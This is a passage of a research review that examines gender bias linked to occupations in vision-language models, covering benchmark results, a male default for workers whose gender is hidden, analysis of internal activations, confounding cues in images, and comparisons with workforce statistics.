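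Because the biases resemble labour statistics, Xiao and colleagues suggest that they come from the training data. But Kay and colleagues found that popular beliefs also resemble those statistics, so the correlation does not establish where the biases come from.

### Are more capable models more biased?

Xiao and colleagues found that bias increased as models got better at recognising jobs, and called the trend "likely inevitable". They suggested three causes: larger language models, more training data, and training on human feedback. In their results for the 15 open models, accuracy and average pair bias are strongly correlated (0.86).

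Many of these models, however, chose answers largely by their position. In ten of the 15, swapping the order of the two options changed accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the change was 96 points, which means it picked the same letter almost every time. A model that always picks option A has no gender bias, because neither the job nor the gender affects its answer.

The other five models were much less sensitive to the order and recognised 72–78% of the jobs. Their average bias was 5.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the first ten. Among these five, the correlation between accuracy and bias disappears (−0.15). Five models with similar accuracy can't rule out a trend, but accuracy doesn't explain all the differences in their bias. InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 were equally accurate but had biases of 4.1 and 6.5 points. The clearest finding is that the task can reveal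 bias only in models that are able to do it.

Nor can the trend continue indefinitely, since a model that was certain of every job would have no bias on this test.

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* also concludes that the newest and most powerful models were the most biased, and calls this surprising. It ranks models by the number of occupations with a significant difference, which partly depends on how much a model's answers vary from picture to picture. With one answer for each person in a set of 500 men and 500 women, a difference needs to be about 0.21 standard deviations to pass the 0.1% threshold. That is 2.1 points if the "yes" probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.6 points if the standard deviation is 3. A model whose answers vary less can therefore have significant differences in more occupations, even if those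 differences are smaller.

The choice of language model is another complication, but it doesn't explain the results on its own. The two LLaVA-1.6 models built on Vicuna, one of which has 13 billion parameters, were among the less biased. The smaller LLaVA-1.6 model built on Mistral had significant differences for 72% of occupations. The researchers think Vicuna also explains the low bias of the LLaVA-1.5 series, but that series includes BakLLaVA, which uses an earlier version of Mistral and had significant differences for fewer than 40% of occupations.

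InternVL2-26B, a large model, had significant differences for more than 80% of occupations, but it often avoided answering. Across all the study's questions, including those about personality and skills, its most likely answer was "unsure" 57% of the time, compared with less than 15% of the time for 12 of the 22 models. Judged only by the answers a user would see, it might look less biased than many smaller models.

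In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.18) between model size and gender bias in stories written by 16 open models. They gave 20 models in total a photograph of a supposed user, asked for a story about an imaginary person, and checked whether the characters' jobs and other traits depended on the user's gender. On a bias scale with a maximum of 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5 and InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.0. The largest LLaVA-1.6 model had the lowest bias in its series, but in the study of 40 occupations, a LLaVA-1.6 model of the same size had the most significant differences in its series.

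Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, showed 23 open models artificial pictures of two people and asked questions whose answers the pictures didn't show, such as which person was the secretary. They measured how often each model chose "unknown". In the Qwen2.5-VL series, the rate rose steadily from 13% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest. In InternVL3.5, the rate was 57% with 8 billion parameters but 38% with 38 billion.

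Recognizing people's characteristics accurately doesn't guarantee fair answers. In tests by Rezaei and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision-7B identified the relevant characteristic in 93% of cases, about as well as the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, but it hardly ever chose "unknown". These results combine gender with six other categories, including age and religion, and they measure how often models abstain rather than how closely their answers match workforce data.

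Two other studies also found mixed patterns. *Edu-MMBias* (2026), a study of social bias in education, found that bias fell with model size in the LLaVA series, but in Qwen3-VL it peaked at 8 billion parameters and was lower at 32 billion. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined 194 models such as CLIP. Larger models were usually better at ordinary image recognition (correlation 0.68), but size had almost no correlation with performance (0.05) on a test with several misleading cues at once. That test used pictures of cars rather than workers, so it is only indirect evidence about occupations.

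Repeating the 2024 comparisons on current models is difficult because many now decline such questions. Hirota and colleagues sampled 300 prompts from the benchmark with 40 occupations, which also covers personality and skills. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 97% of them, and InternVL3.5-38B gave none to 71%. With an open model, researchers can still read the probability of "yes" when it refuses to answer. For commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities, the 2024 study suggested counting written answers and found that this barely changed its list of the most gendered occupations, but with so many refusals there are now few answers to count.

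## The male default and other departures from the workforce

When a picture hides a worker's gender, open vision-language assistants usually predict that the worker is a man, even in occupations where most workers are women. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found this in all four models they tested: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. No such consistent lean towards men has appeared in tests using pictures where the person's gender is visible.

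### Neutral descriptions, male guesses

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of faceless or obscured workers. One person checked every picture and discarded any with a visible sign of gender. The final set had 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations.

When the prompt was "Describe what this person is doing", the two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA mentioned a man in 21% of its descriptions and a woman in 3%, averaged over the occupations. It described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the maids and cleaners as men.

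The forced-choice prompt, which asked for a one-word guess, produced very different results. All four models answered "male" for every construction worker, firefighter, delivery driver and chef. The table gives the percentage of "female" answers for the other 11 occupations.

| Occupation | Workforce share | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 7.0% | 37% | 42% | 12% | 12% |
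| Scientist | 49.4% | 12% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 15% | 17% | 12% | 18% |
| Waiter | 69.8% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Librarian | 84.9% | 37% | 48% | 22% | 23% |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 28% | 28% | 3% | 17% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% |
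| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

No model gave mostly "female" answers for a majority-male job. For the nine majority-female jobs, "female" was the more common answer in only nine of the 36 combinations of model and job. Makeup artist was the only job for which all four models usually answered "female". The models answered "male" for 88–97% of the pictures of hairdressers, although 92% of hairdressers are women. A few results, such as the 53% for nurses in InternVL2.5, are too close to 50% to establish which answer was more common, because a percentage from 60 pictures has a margin of error of about 13 points.

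For maids and cleaners, each model answered "female" for only one of the 60 pictures. Some of the pictures may look more like janitors than maids, but women are 36% of janitors, so this would explain only part of the gap between the models' answers and the workforce data.

A male default that worked the same way in every job would divide the odds of a "female" answer by a fixed number. The results for scientists suggest a divisor of about seven for Qwen2-VL, because their workforce is almost evenly split and the model answered "female" for 12% of them. Dividing the workforce odds by seven predicts "female" answers for 22% of florists, 45% of librarians and 88% of makeup artists, fairly close to the model's actual 15%, 37% and 88%. But it also predicts 62% for hairdressers, 48% for maids and 1% for pilots, where the model's figures were 12%, 2% and 37%. The calculation is rough, since answers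 may not reflect probabilities, but errors this large suggest that something specific to those jobs or their pictures also affects the guess.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also asked Qwen2-VL to list the visual cues before guessing a person's gender. For one florist, the model wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the occupation isn't gender-specific, then answered "male". The researchers conclude that the model has learned the stereotype and overrides it. This is a single example, and a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

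### The internal score

The internal score, called the Latent Association Leaning Score, tests whether a model that answers "male" also has a male lean in its activations. It compares each image patch with the 20 nearest words in balanced lists of male and female terms, then averages over the patches with the strongest lean. It requires no extra training because an existing method, LatentLens, converts the patches into the space of the words. The researchers calculated the score at many layers, the successive stages of computation in the language model, to see how the lean changes as the model computes its answer.

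The paper lists 21 words for each gender, but the full reference set must be larger. One check uses the 50 nearest entries, so with only these 42 words it would always include all 21 for each gender and give zero.

Several checks suggest that the score detects gender. Adding a man to a picture of a kitchen produced a male lean in the patches that showed him, and adding a woman produced a female lean. Shuffling the gender labels of the words removed 98% of the signal. Using 10 or 50 neighbours instead of 20 changed the measured gap between the genders by less than 15%.

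The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the activations for 200 pictures with visible gender, which was up to 97% accurate. On ambiguous pictures, its probability of "female" correlated with the score at 0.52, so the two share about a quarter of their variation. The reported p-value of 0.003 implies that this comparison used only about 30 pictures.

A female score for a florist could still come from the flowers rather than the person, because the strongest patches can be anywhere in the picture. Ten pictures without people scored near zero, which is evidence against this, but scoring empty flower shops and classrooms would be a more direct test.

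### Three patterns across the layers

Marin-Llobet and colleagues sorted the occupations by two results: the direction of the score in the middle layers, and the majority answer to the forced-choice prompt with all four models pooled. Three patterns emerged:

- **Male inside and out.** Firefighters, construction workers and similar jobs have a male lean from the start, and most keep it or strengthen it through the last layer. Maids and cleaners belong here too, despite their mostly female workforce.
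- **Female inside and out.** For nurses and makeup artists, the female lean peaks about three quarters of the way through the network, then declines but remains clearly female.
- **Female inside, male out.** For florists, hairdressers, preschool teachers and others, a weaker female lean builds up in the middle layers and collapses near the end, in several cases turning male.

No occupation that leaned male in the internal representations received mostly "female" answers. The researchers describe the late layers as a filter that lets male associations through and suppresses female ones.

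The distinction between the second and third patterns is slight. Pooled across the models, 57% of answers for nurses were "female", compared with 47% for preschool teachers, so the two occupations fall under different patterns. In Qwen2-VL alone, the figure for preschool teachers was 60%, so that model's answers agree with its internal gender association.

A stronger collapse also does not consistently go with fewer "female" answers. LLaVA has the mildest collapse of the four models, with female leans shrinking towards zero instead of turning male. Yet it gave the fewest "female" answers, 12% on average, compared with 18% for InternVL2.5, which has the strongest collapse, and 24% for each Qwen model. Four models are too few to test the relationship, but if the collapse acted as a simple filter, LLaVA should have given the most "female" answers and InternVL2.5 the fewest.

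The patch scores at the final layer can't be what turns a "female" answer into "male". These models compute the answer at the end of the prompt, and that position collects information from the image patches layer by layer, so whatever the final layer does to the patches comes too late to affect the answer. A drop in the scores a few layers earlier could affect it, so the filter remains possible.

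### Clothing colour, the base model and job names

To see what affects the score, the researchers changed one item of clothing and kept the rest of the picture the same. Pink scrubs strengthened the female lean for nurses in Qwen2-VL, and a pink hat roughly halved the male lean for construction workers. They measured the internal score, not the answers. Still, the result suggests that a model's figure for nurses may depend partly on the colour of scrubs the image generator drew.

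Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared Qwen2-VL with its base version, which had no instruction training. Both versions had a female lean for nurses and florists in their middle layers, and both showed the late collapse, though it was milder in the base version. The researchers conclude that pretraining creates the asymmetry and later training amplifies it. The comparison covers one model and 25 pictures per occupation, and it doesn't show how the base version would answer the forced-choice prompt.

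They also gave Qwen2-VL occupation names without images. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female lean grew towards the output. They take this to mean that the collapse is specific to images.

### Changing the activations

A score that changes along with the answer could be a by-product, so the researchers intervened on the activations in two ways.

The first test took the direction that separates female from male words and removed it from every image patch at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, using 20 pictures for each of seven occupations. "Female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. Firefighters stayed at 0%. The four drops equal 7, 4, 2 and 3 pictures, so only the drop for nurses is much larger than a few changed answers.

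In the second test, the researchers added a female direction, calculated from pictures of visible women and men, to the models' activations. The test used 30 pictures for each of three occupations where the answers were mostly "male". As the researchers added more of the direction, Qwen2-VL's share of "female" answers rose from 22% to 100%. LLaVA's share reached about 97% before its output began to break down. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect, which makes it unlikely that the answers changed just because the intervention damaged the activations. The paper describes this control for the second test only.

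Together, the tests are good evidence that gender information in the middle layers influences the answer, but weaker evidence for a filter, because adding a strong female direction is rather like putting a woman in the picture. Adding it in the late layers had no effect, but activations there are several times larger, so the same addition is a proportionally smaller change. The researchers say they have not identified which components cause the late collapse.

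### Could the pictures explain the result?

"Male" would often be a reasonable answer if Gemini 2.5 Flash drew faceless workers with male bodies. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested what the generator draws by default, using four neutral prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Software classified 93.7% of 1,600 Gemini images as women, so Gemini has no general tendency to draw men. The software classified 70.6% of the images from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men.

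But those images showed faces, and their prompts named no occupation. A generator may behave differently when the prompt includes a job. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that Stable Diffusion models, an open family of image generators, depicted men in 57.6% of the images for historically female occupations. Balestri's result makes the objection less likely to be correct but doesn't rule it out for Gemini's images of hairdressers, which show no faces.

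Another limitation is that only one annotator checked the pictures. That person could reject pictures showing a beard or a dress but might miss a broad back or large hands, and agreement between annotators cannot be measured. It would be better to have several people guess each worker's gender without seeing the prompt. If they mostly guessed "male" for the hairdressers, the reason could be male bodies in the pictures or the annotators' own male default. Showing them only the figure, without its setting, would help to distinguish these explanations.

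Real photographs would avoid the problem, but the researchers used them for only two occupations, construction workers and nurses, with ten pictures each. The nurse set also includes doctors. In Qwen2-VL, the internal score changed similarly across the layers for photographs and generated pictures, with a correlation of 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses.

The second correlation wasn't significant (p = 0.122), which the researchers attribute to the small number of photographs. But the p-values for both correlations match a sample of seven points, presumably the layers they measured. If so, more photographs would make the averages steadier but wouldn't add any points.

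The choice of occupations in the photographs is a bigger limitation. Qwen2-VL usually answered "male" for generated pictures of construction workers and "female" for generated pictures of nurses, matching the workforce majority in both jobs. The photographs include none of the jobs where its answers went against that majority, such as hairdressers and babysitters, so the evidence for the most striking part of the male default comes only from generated pictures.

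### Could the prompt explain it?

People rarely ask an assistant to guess a hidden gender in one word. Marin-Llobet and colleagues call the prompt "a controlled probe" and don't present it as a realistic use. For three of the four models, the male default appeared only under this prompt.

LLaVA's ordinary descriptions weaken the objection. When not asked to mention gender, it described 43% of florists as men and 2% as women, and 37% of babysitters as men and none as women. Its answers for hairdressers, however, depended on the prompt. LLaVA described 27% of them as women and 8% as men, but answered "female" for only 3% under the forced-choice prompt. For at least 14 of the 60 pictures, it therefore described a woman under one prompt and answered "male" under the other.

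Word order may contribute to the male default, since both forced-choice prompts name "male" before "female". Xiao and colleagues found that most of the models they tested chose answers largely by position. A preference for the first option would lower the percentage of "female" answers in every job without much changing how the jobs rank, and the four models' results resemble this pattern. Asking "female or male?" about the same pictures would show how much of the default comes from word order.

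The researchers are more concerned about systems that use a model's internal vectors, for example to search or rank images, without generating an answer. In a preliminary test, they found the nearest neighbours of each ambiguous picture among pictures of visible women and men. About 70–80% of the neighbours were female for pictures of florists and preschool teachers, and almost none were for construction workers. A search system built on these vectors might therefore lean female for florists even though the model answers "male". But the women in the comparison pictures were in indoor service settings and the men in outdoor physical ones, so the matches may reflect the scene instead of gender.

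### VisoGender, where gender is visible

In an earlier test, models departed from workforce data in both directions. Hall and colleagues balanced the VISOGENDER pictures to show equal numbers of women and men in each of the 23 occupations. A third of the pictures show a worker with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope, and the rest show a worker with another person, such as a patient.

In the pronoun test, the model has to match the worker with "his" or "her". The measure of bias is the accuracy gap:

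gap = accuracy for men − accuracy for women

With one person in the picture, CLIP was 92% accurate on average but 14 points more accurate for women than for men. With two people, its accuracy fell to 57% and the gap in favor of women grew to 27 points. BLIP-2, a model that writes captions, was 9 points more accurate for women in one-person pictures and 7 points more accurate for men in two-person pictures. When the two people differed in gender, most models did worse than chance, so the harder pictures partly test whether a model can distinguish the worker from the patient.

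In the retrieval test, contrastive encoders rank pictures for a neutral caption such as "the doctor and their patient". Half of the available pictures show a woman in the job, so an unbiased search would return equal numbers of men and women on average. About 58% of CLIP's top ten pictures showed men. DeCLIP's share was similar, and the other four encoders ranged from an even split to about 56% men.

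CLIP therefore favoured women in one test and men in the other. The first test compares two captions for one picture, while the second compares many pictures for one caption. If the caption with "her" were slightly closer to every picture, CLIP would choose "her" too often and make more mistakes on men. This would not affect the second test, because its caption contains "their".

The comparison with workforce data gave weak results. Hall and colleagues report that BLIP-2's accuracy gap followed the US figures, with men easier to resolve in jobs with fewer women, while CLIP's gap showed no pattern. In their appendix, they correlated accuracy with the share of men in each job for each pairing of genders, and found no correlation they considered significant. The strongest of the eight was −0.53, for BLIP-2 on female workers pictured with men. With 23 occupations, that correlation would pass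 the usual 5% threshold on its own, but not after a standard correction for eight tests.

Small samples may explain why CLIP's gap didn't track the workforce data. The two-person pictures show only 10 female and 10 male workers per occupation. At CLIP's accuracy, each occupation's gap has a standard error of about 22 points, which is large enough to hide a moderate relationship.

In the retrieval test, CLIP and two versions of OpenCLIP tended to return more men for jobs with more men in the workforce, but the correlation was slight and not significant. CLIP's results varied between occupations no more than random rankings did (the standard deviations were 0.22 and 0.23, on the study's scale from −1 to 1). The test therefore gives fair evidence that CLIP favours pictures of men overall, but almost none about which occupations it links with men.

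Newer assistants also differ in whether they make more errors on women or on men. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) repeated the pronoun test on six open models. With two people in the picture, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had an error rate 45 points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-Vision's was 36 points higher for men. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, from the same series as two of the models with a male default, had gaps of less than 4 points in opposite directions.

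The result can also depend on what the model is shown before the question. On pictures of one person, MiniCPM's error rate was 28 points higher for women than for men. When Xiang and colleagues first showed it eight examples of women, its error rate was 27 points higher for men. The same models had gaps of less than 2 points when they wrote captions. The researchers warn against judging a model's gender bias from a single dataset or task.

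### How models can follow the workforce and still default to male

The finding that models follow the workforce comes mainly from tests using images in which the person's gender is visible. In the study of 40 occupations and the benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, the model is shown a woman or a man and answers a question about the person's job. It doesn't have to supply a gender, so a tendency to answer "male" has little chance to affect the result. When the person's gender is ambiguous, the setting suggests the job and the model has to guess the gender, which exposes the male default.

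One model, LLaVA-1.6 with the Mistral language model, was used in both kinds of test. Its gender associations correlated highly with workforce shares in the study of 40 occupations. On the ambiguous pictures, however, it answered "female" only 12% of the time, although women average 58% of the workforce in the jobs pictured.

All four models order the 15 jobs roughly as the workforce does, but their forced-choice percentages are far too low for most of the majority-female jobs. The Spearman correlation between these percentages and the workforce shares is 0.68 for Qwen2-VL, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.73 for LLaVA and 0.77 for InternVL2.5. LLaVA has the lowest average percentage of the four but the second-highest correlation.

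### Current commercial models

Commercial models are harder to test because many refuse to infer things about a person in an image. Hirota and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no usable answer to 98% of the prompts they sampled from the 40-occupation benchmark, and GPT-5's rate was about the same.

The study's story-writing test, which shows the model a photograph of its supposed user, had no refusals. In all four commercial models tested, the characters' jobs depended on the user's gender. GPT-4o's stories included software developers much more often for male users. On the scale from 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 22 and GPT-4o 26. The commercial models, including GPT-5, averaged 19, and the 16 open models averaged 35. The test can't detect a male default because the user's gender is visible and the score ignores the characters' gender. The study also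 doesn't compare the jobs with workforce data.

Commercial models show some evidence of a male default when they write text without pictures. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) had six language models complete stories about animals. GPT-5.1 made the main character masculine in 65% of its stories and feminine in 2%, while people completing similar stories chose a masculine character 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided gender in 62% of its stories, but about nine in ten of its gendered main characters were masculine. Animals have no occupation, so these figures can't be compared with a workforce share.

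No published study appears to have tested a commercial model on gender-ambiguous pictures of workers. Gemini supplied the pictures for the test of the four open models but was not tested itself. Hirota and colleagues included no Gemini model and no model newer than GPT-5. The current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore remain untested for a male default in pictures of workers, as do newer open models such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

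Researchers could avoid most refusals by combining the two methods. They would show the model an image of a gender-ambiguous worker, ask for a short story about that person's day, and count the pronouns. They would need a separate count for stories that avoid gender, because those could make up most of the answers.

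## Whether a departure shows a learned stereotype

When a model's figure for a job differs from the workforce share, a stereotype is only one possible explanation. The researcher may have matched the job to the wrong category, the pictures of men may have different backgrounds from the pictures of women, or the model may give the same answer for every job. Calling the departure a learned stereotype requires four premises:

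1. The gap is real, and would remain with other pictures, a larger survey or another reasonable job category.
2. The gap reflects gender and not some other cue in the pictures.
3. The model learned it from data.
4. Its direction matches what people believe about the job, where that differs from who does the job.

A stereotype here means a widely held belief about which gender does a job. Suppose women hold half the posts in an occupation but most people think of it as men's work. If a model associates the job more with men, its departure from the workforce data matches the stereotype. The stereotype can't explain a departure toward women.

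### Is the gap real?

Both sides of the comparison have sampling error, and the standard error of the gap combines them:

standard error of gap = √(model's standard error² + workforce standard error²)

In the test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 12% of 60 pictures of hairdressers, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Women make up 92% of hairdressers in the US workforce data. Even if hairdressing had only 50,000 workers, the fewest for which BLS publishes a percentage, the rough constants used earlier would give that share a standard error of about 3.9 points. The combined standard error would be 5.7 points. The 80-point gap is about 14 times that, so sampling error can't explain it.

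A doubtful match between a job title and a workforce category is a bigger threat, because it can remove a gap altogether.

Tests that compare pictures of women with pictures of men also need a comparison with random groups, like the label swap that Konavoor and colleagues used. Weng, Gao and colleagues (*Images Speak Louder than Words*, 2024) tested GLIP, a model that finds and names objects in pictures. For each object, they compared how often the model wrongly reported it in pictures of men and in pictures of women, then added up the differences. The total for the COCO photographs was 1.43. Comparing two random halves of the men's pictures gave 0.28, and two halves of the women's gave 0.36, so most of the difference between the genders is not due to chance. On a second collection, the total was 0.76 and the random halves gave 0.34 and 0.38. Chance could account for up to half of that total,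 though the halves vary more than the full sets because they contain fewer pictures.

### Gender or another cue?

Photographs of women and men differ in more than the person's gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues tested how well a classifier trained on only colour, background or objects could predict the person's gender. They used four collections of photographs with gender labels. For colour, they shrank each picture to 8 × 8 pixels; for background, they blacked out the person; and for objects, they kept only a list of the things that software detected. Half of the pictures showed women, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

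Next, they changed one feature at a time while keeping the person's gender recognisable. They asked six assistants questions like those in the study of 40 occupations, and again scored bias as the gap between "yes" answers about men and about women. The table shows how much the score changed, relative to its original size, under the weakest version of each edit. The medians cover the 19 combinations of model and collection in the published results.

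| Feature | Accuracy of predicting gender from it | Weakest edit | Median change in score | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 71–81% | black out 10% of objects | 19% | 49% |
| Background | 58–66% | slight blur | 20% | 175% |
| Colour | 56–68% | small shift in hue | 3% | 23% |
| Lighting | 50–60% | small change in brightness | 2% | 6% |

Slightly blurring the background changed the score by up to 175%, while masking 10% of objects changed it by at most 49%. The study's headline figure of 175% is the maximum across both edits. Either edit typically changed the score by about a fifth.

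Relative changes look large when the original score is small. The researchers left out scores below half a percentage point, but a 175% change in a score just above that limit is still less than one point. The percentages also don't show whether an edit strengthened or weakened the bias. The score combines questions about jobs with questions about personality and skills, so the effect on jobs alone could be different.

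Some of these cues, such as the skirt in one of the study's lists of detected objects, are part of how people show gender. A test of gender bias should arguably keep them, and Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that removing everything that goes with gender can remove useful information. Another objection is that any edit might disturb the models. The lighting results weaken this objection, because even strong changes in brightness usually moved the score by less than 10%, but a brighter picture still looks natural, unlike one with black patches.

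The edits also changed which models looked biased. On one collection of pictures, Qwen2-VL was the least biased assistant before masking and the second most biased after it. CLIP models were less sensitive, with changes of up to 43% from a slight blur. But when SigLIP, a similar encoder, was used to search for "a photo of an unkind person", blurring the backgrounds replaced nine of the top ten results.

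Weng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that surroundings matter. When they masked the people in the COCO pictures, GLIP's total fell from 1.43 to 0.97, so about two thirds of the difference between "men's" and "women's" pictures remained with no person visible. The remaining difference must come from the surroundings, the outline of the mask or chance.

An invented example shows how a background can pass for gender. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Could this person be a manager?" at these rates:

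| | Office background | Kitchen background |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 42% | 32% |
| Women | 40% | 30% |

Gender makes a difference of 2 points and the background a difference of 10. If 90% of the men but only 10% of the women are in offices, the averages are 41% for men and 31% for women, so the study reports a gender gap of 10 points. Showing every person against both backgrounds would recover the 2-point difference due to gender. The edited pairs that Xiao and colleagues generated are a step towards this.

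Age is harder to separate from gender because it is an attribute of the person. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women appear younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference. The gap is widest in high-status, high-paying jobs. A model that links older faces with senior posts would therefore seem to link men with those posts. Researchers can check for this by comparing women and men of the same apparent age.

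Cropping pictures to the face removes most of the scene. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) tested five open models on 420 cropped faces, 30 for each combination of two genders and seven racial groups. The models had to choose one of 32 labels for each face, with or without giving a reason. They chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, and "business owner" and "criminal" more often for men. Asking for reasons did not remove these differences but reduced some of the highest counts. The count for "criminal" fell from 8 to 5, which is too small a change to mean much.

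The reasons a model gives are poor evidence about which cue it used. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave smiling as its reason for labelling a man an engineer and also for labelling a woman a homemaker, so the smile can't explain why the labels differed. Desai and colleagues conclude that such reasons are often rationalisations after the fact. A cropped face can still include context, such as the pink shirt and hat that one model cited to justify "homemaker". Their argument that a crop has no context, and that any association must therefore come from the model's own bias, is too strong.

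Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a test free of misleading cues, and recommend publishing each bias score together with its sensitivity to edits. They consider a model with a score of 0.05 and an average change of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with 0.03 and 50%. They also suggest a combined figure:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × average change)

Here α is a weight that the user chooses. With α = 1 the two models get 0.055 and 0.045, so the less stable one still looks better. The order reverses only when α is above 2. Publishing the two numbers separately avoids this arbitrary choice.

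### From workforce to photographs to model

A model can miss the workforce share because its training pictures do, or because it departs from those pictures. The gap splits into two parts:

model − workforce = (model − photographs) + (photographs − workforce)

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence for the second part in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 social categories and had three people label each face. They could match 685 occupations to 2019 BLS figures. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), these occupations averaged 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the pictures. Converted to women's share, (1 − score) ÷ 2, these averages are 46% and 42.5%.

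Online pictures understate women's share of the workers in an occupation by about 3.5 percentage points on average, and the gap could be much larger in individual occupations. Search results also differ from training data because a search engine chooses and ranks them, though the LAION-400M dataset has a surplus of men too.

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether gender shares in training pictures predict those in a model's output, for image generators as well as CLIP. They generated 100 pictures per category with each of two versions of Stable Diffusion. Women's share in the training pictures explained about 64% of the variation in their share in the generated pictures, similar to the result for CLIP. Allowing for a curved relationship added only one to three percentage points. This kind of fit ignores any constant shift, so it could be just as good for a model that understated women's share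 by the same amount in every job.

Image generators seem to exaggerate gender imbalances in their training data, but much of the apparent exaggeration comes from how researchers compare generated images with training images. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) studied Stable Diffusion with 62 occupations. About 25% of the training images with "engineer" in the caption showed women, compared with 10% of the images generated from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". The model seems to have cut women's share by more than half.

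However, many captions mention gender, while the prompts don't. Women were about 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions mentioned gender and 10% in the others. The model did not exaggerate the gender imbalance when compared with pictures whose captions resemble the prompts. People seem to mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Gender was stated in 68% of the captions for female mechanics and 30% of those for male mechanics.

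For each occupation, the researchers measured exaggeration as the distance from an even split in the generated pictures minus the distance in the training pictures. The average across occupations and prompts fell as they made the comparison fairer:

| Comparison | Average exaggeration (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions containing the job title | 12.6 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.7 |
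| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.7 |

Mismatched wording thus accounts for about two thirds of the original figure when the prompts stay the same, and nearly all of it when the captions are used as prompts. The last row is a lower limit, because a caption containing "female mechanic" specifies the gender to draw. Among captions without gender words, the exaggeration was 2.1 points. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the training and generated pictures, so their result doesn't explain reversals.

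The same mismatch probably affects vision-language models. When a test gives an encoder the phrase "a mechanic", the wording most resembles captions that don't mention gender, and those mostly accompany pictures of men. Women's share of all pictures of mechanics would then be the wrong baseline for judging whether the model exaggerates the gender imbalance.

Researchers can't make this comparison without access to the training data. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt named the job but no gender. Seven of the 11 have a female majority in the 2025 BLS data, one (newscaster) has a male majority, and three have no published share. The scarcity of women could come from Midjourney's training pictures, the bare prompts, or both.

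### Where the bias sits

Knowing whether a gender association is in a model's image encoder or its language model would help researchers decide whether to examine captioned pictures or text. There is evidence for both locations.

In GLIP, the image contributes more to the bias than the text does. Masking the person cut the bias total by 33% on COCO, and replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text cut it by 15%. On the second collection, the reductions were 13% and 6%. But the two changes aren't equivalent, because a mask hides clothing, posture and everything else about a person, while the text in this task is little more than a list of object names.

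In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) studied a CLIP model that labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, but also 39% of male doctors. Among the model's 384 attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a picture, they identified four in the last three layers that responded to gender. When they replaced each of these heads' output with its average, the association between a person's gender and the predicted job fell from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing random heads from the same layers didn't have this effect.

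That is a reduction of only 5%, so most of the bias must be elsewhere. The true effect may be even smaller, because the researchers chose the selection thresholds that reduced bias most on the same pictures.

Whether fine-tuning the image side or the text side does more to narrow a gender gap in accuracy depends on the model. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) trained one side at a time on celebrity portraits that went against gender stereotypes, then measured the gap in accuracy between women and men on the two-person VISOGENDER pictures. In CLIP, the gap fell from 30 points to 8 after training the image side and to 17 after training the text side. In PaliGemma2, an assistant from Google, it fell from 45 points to 18 with the image side and to 7 with the text side.

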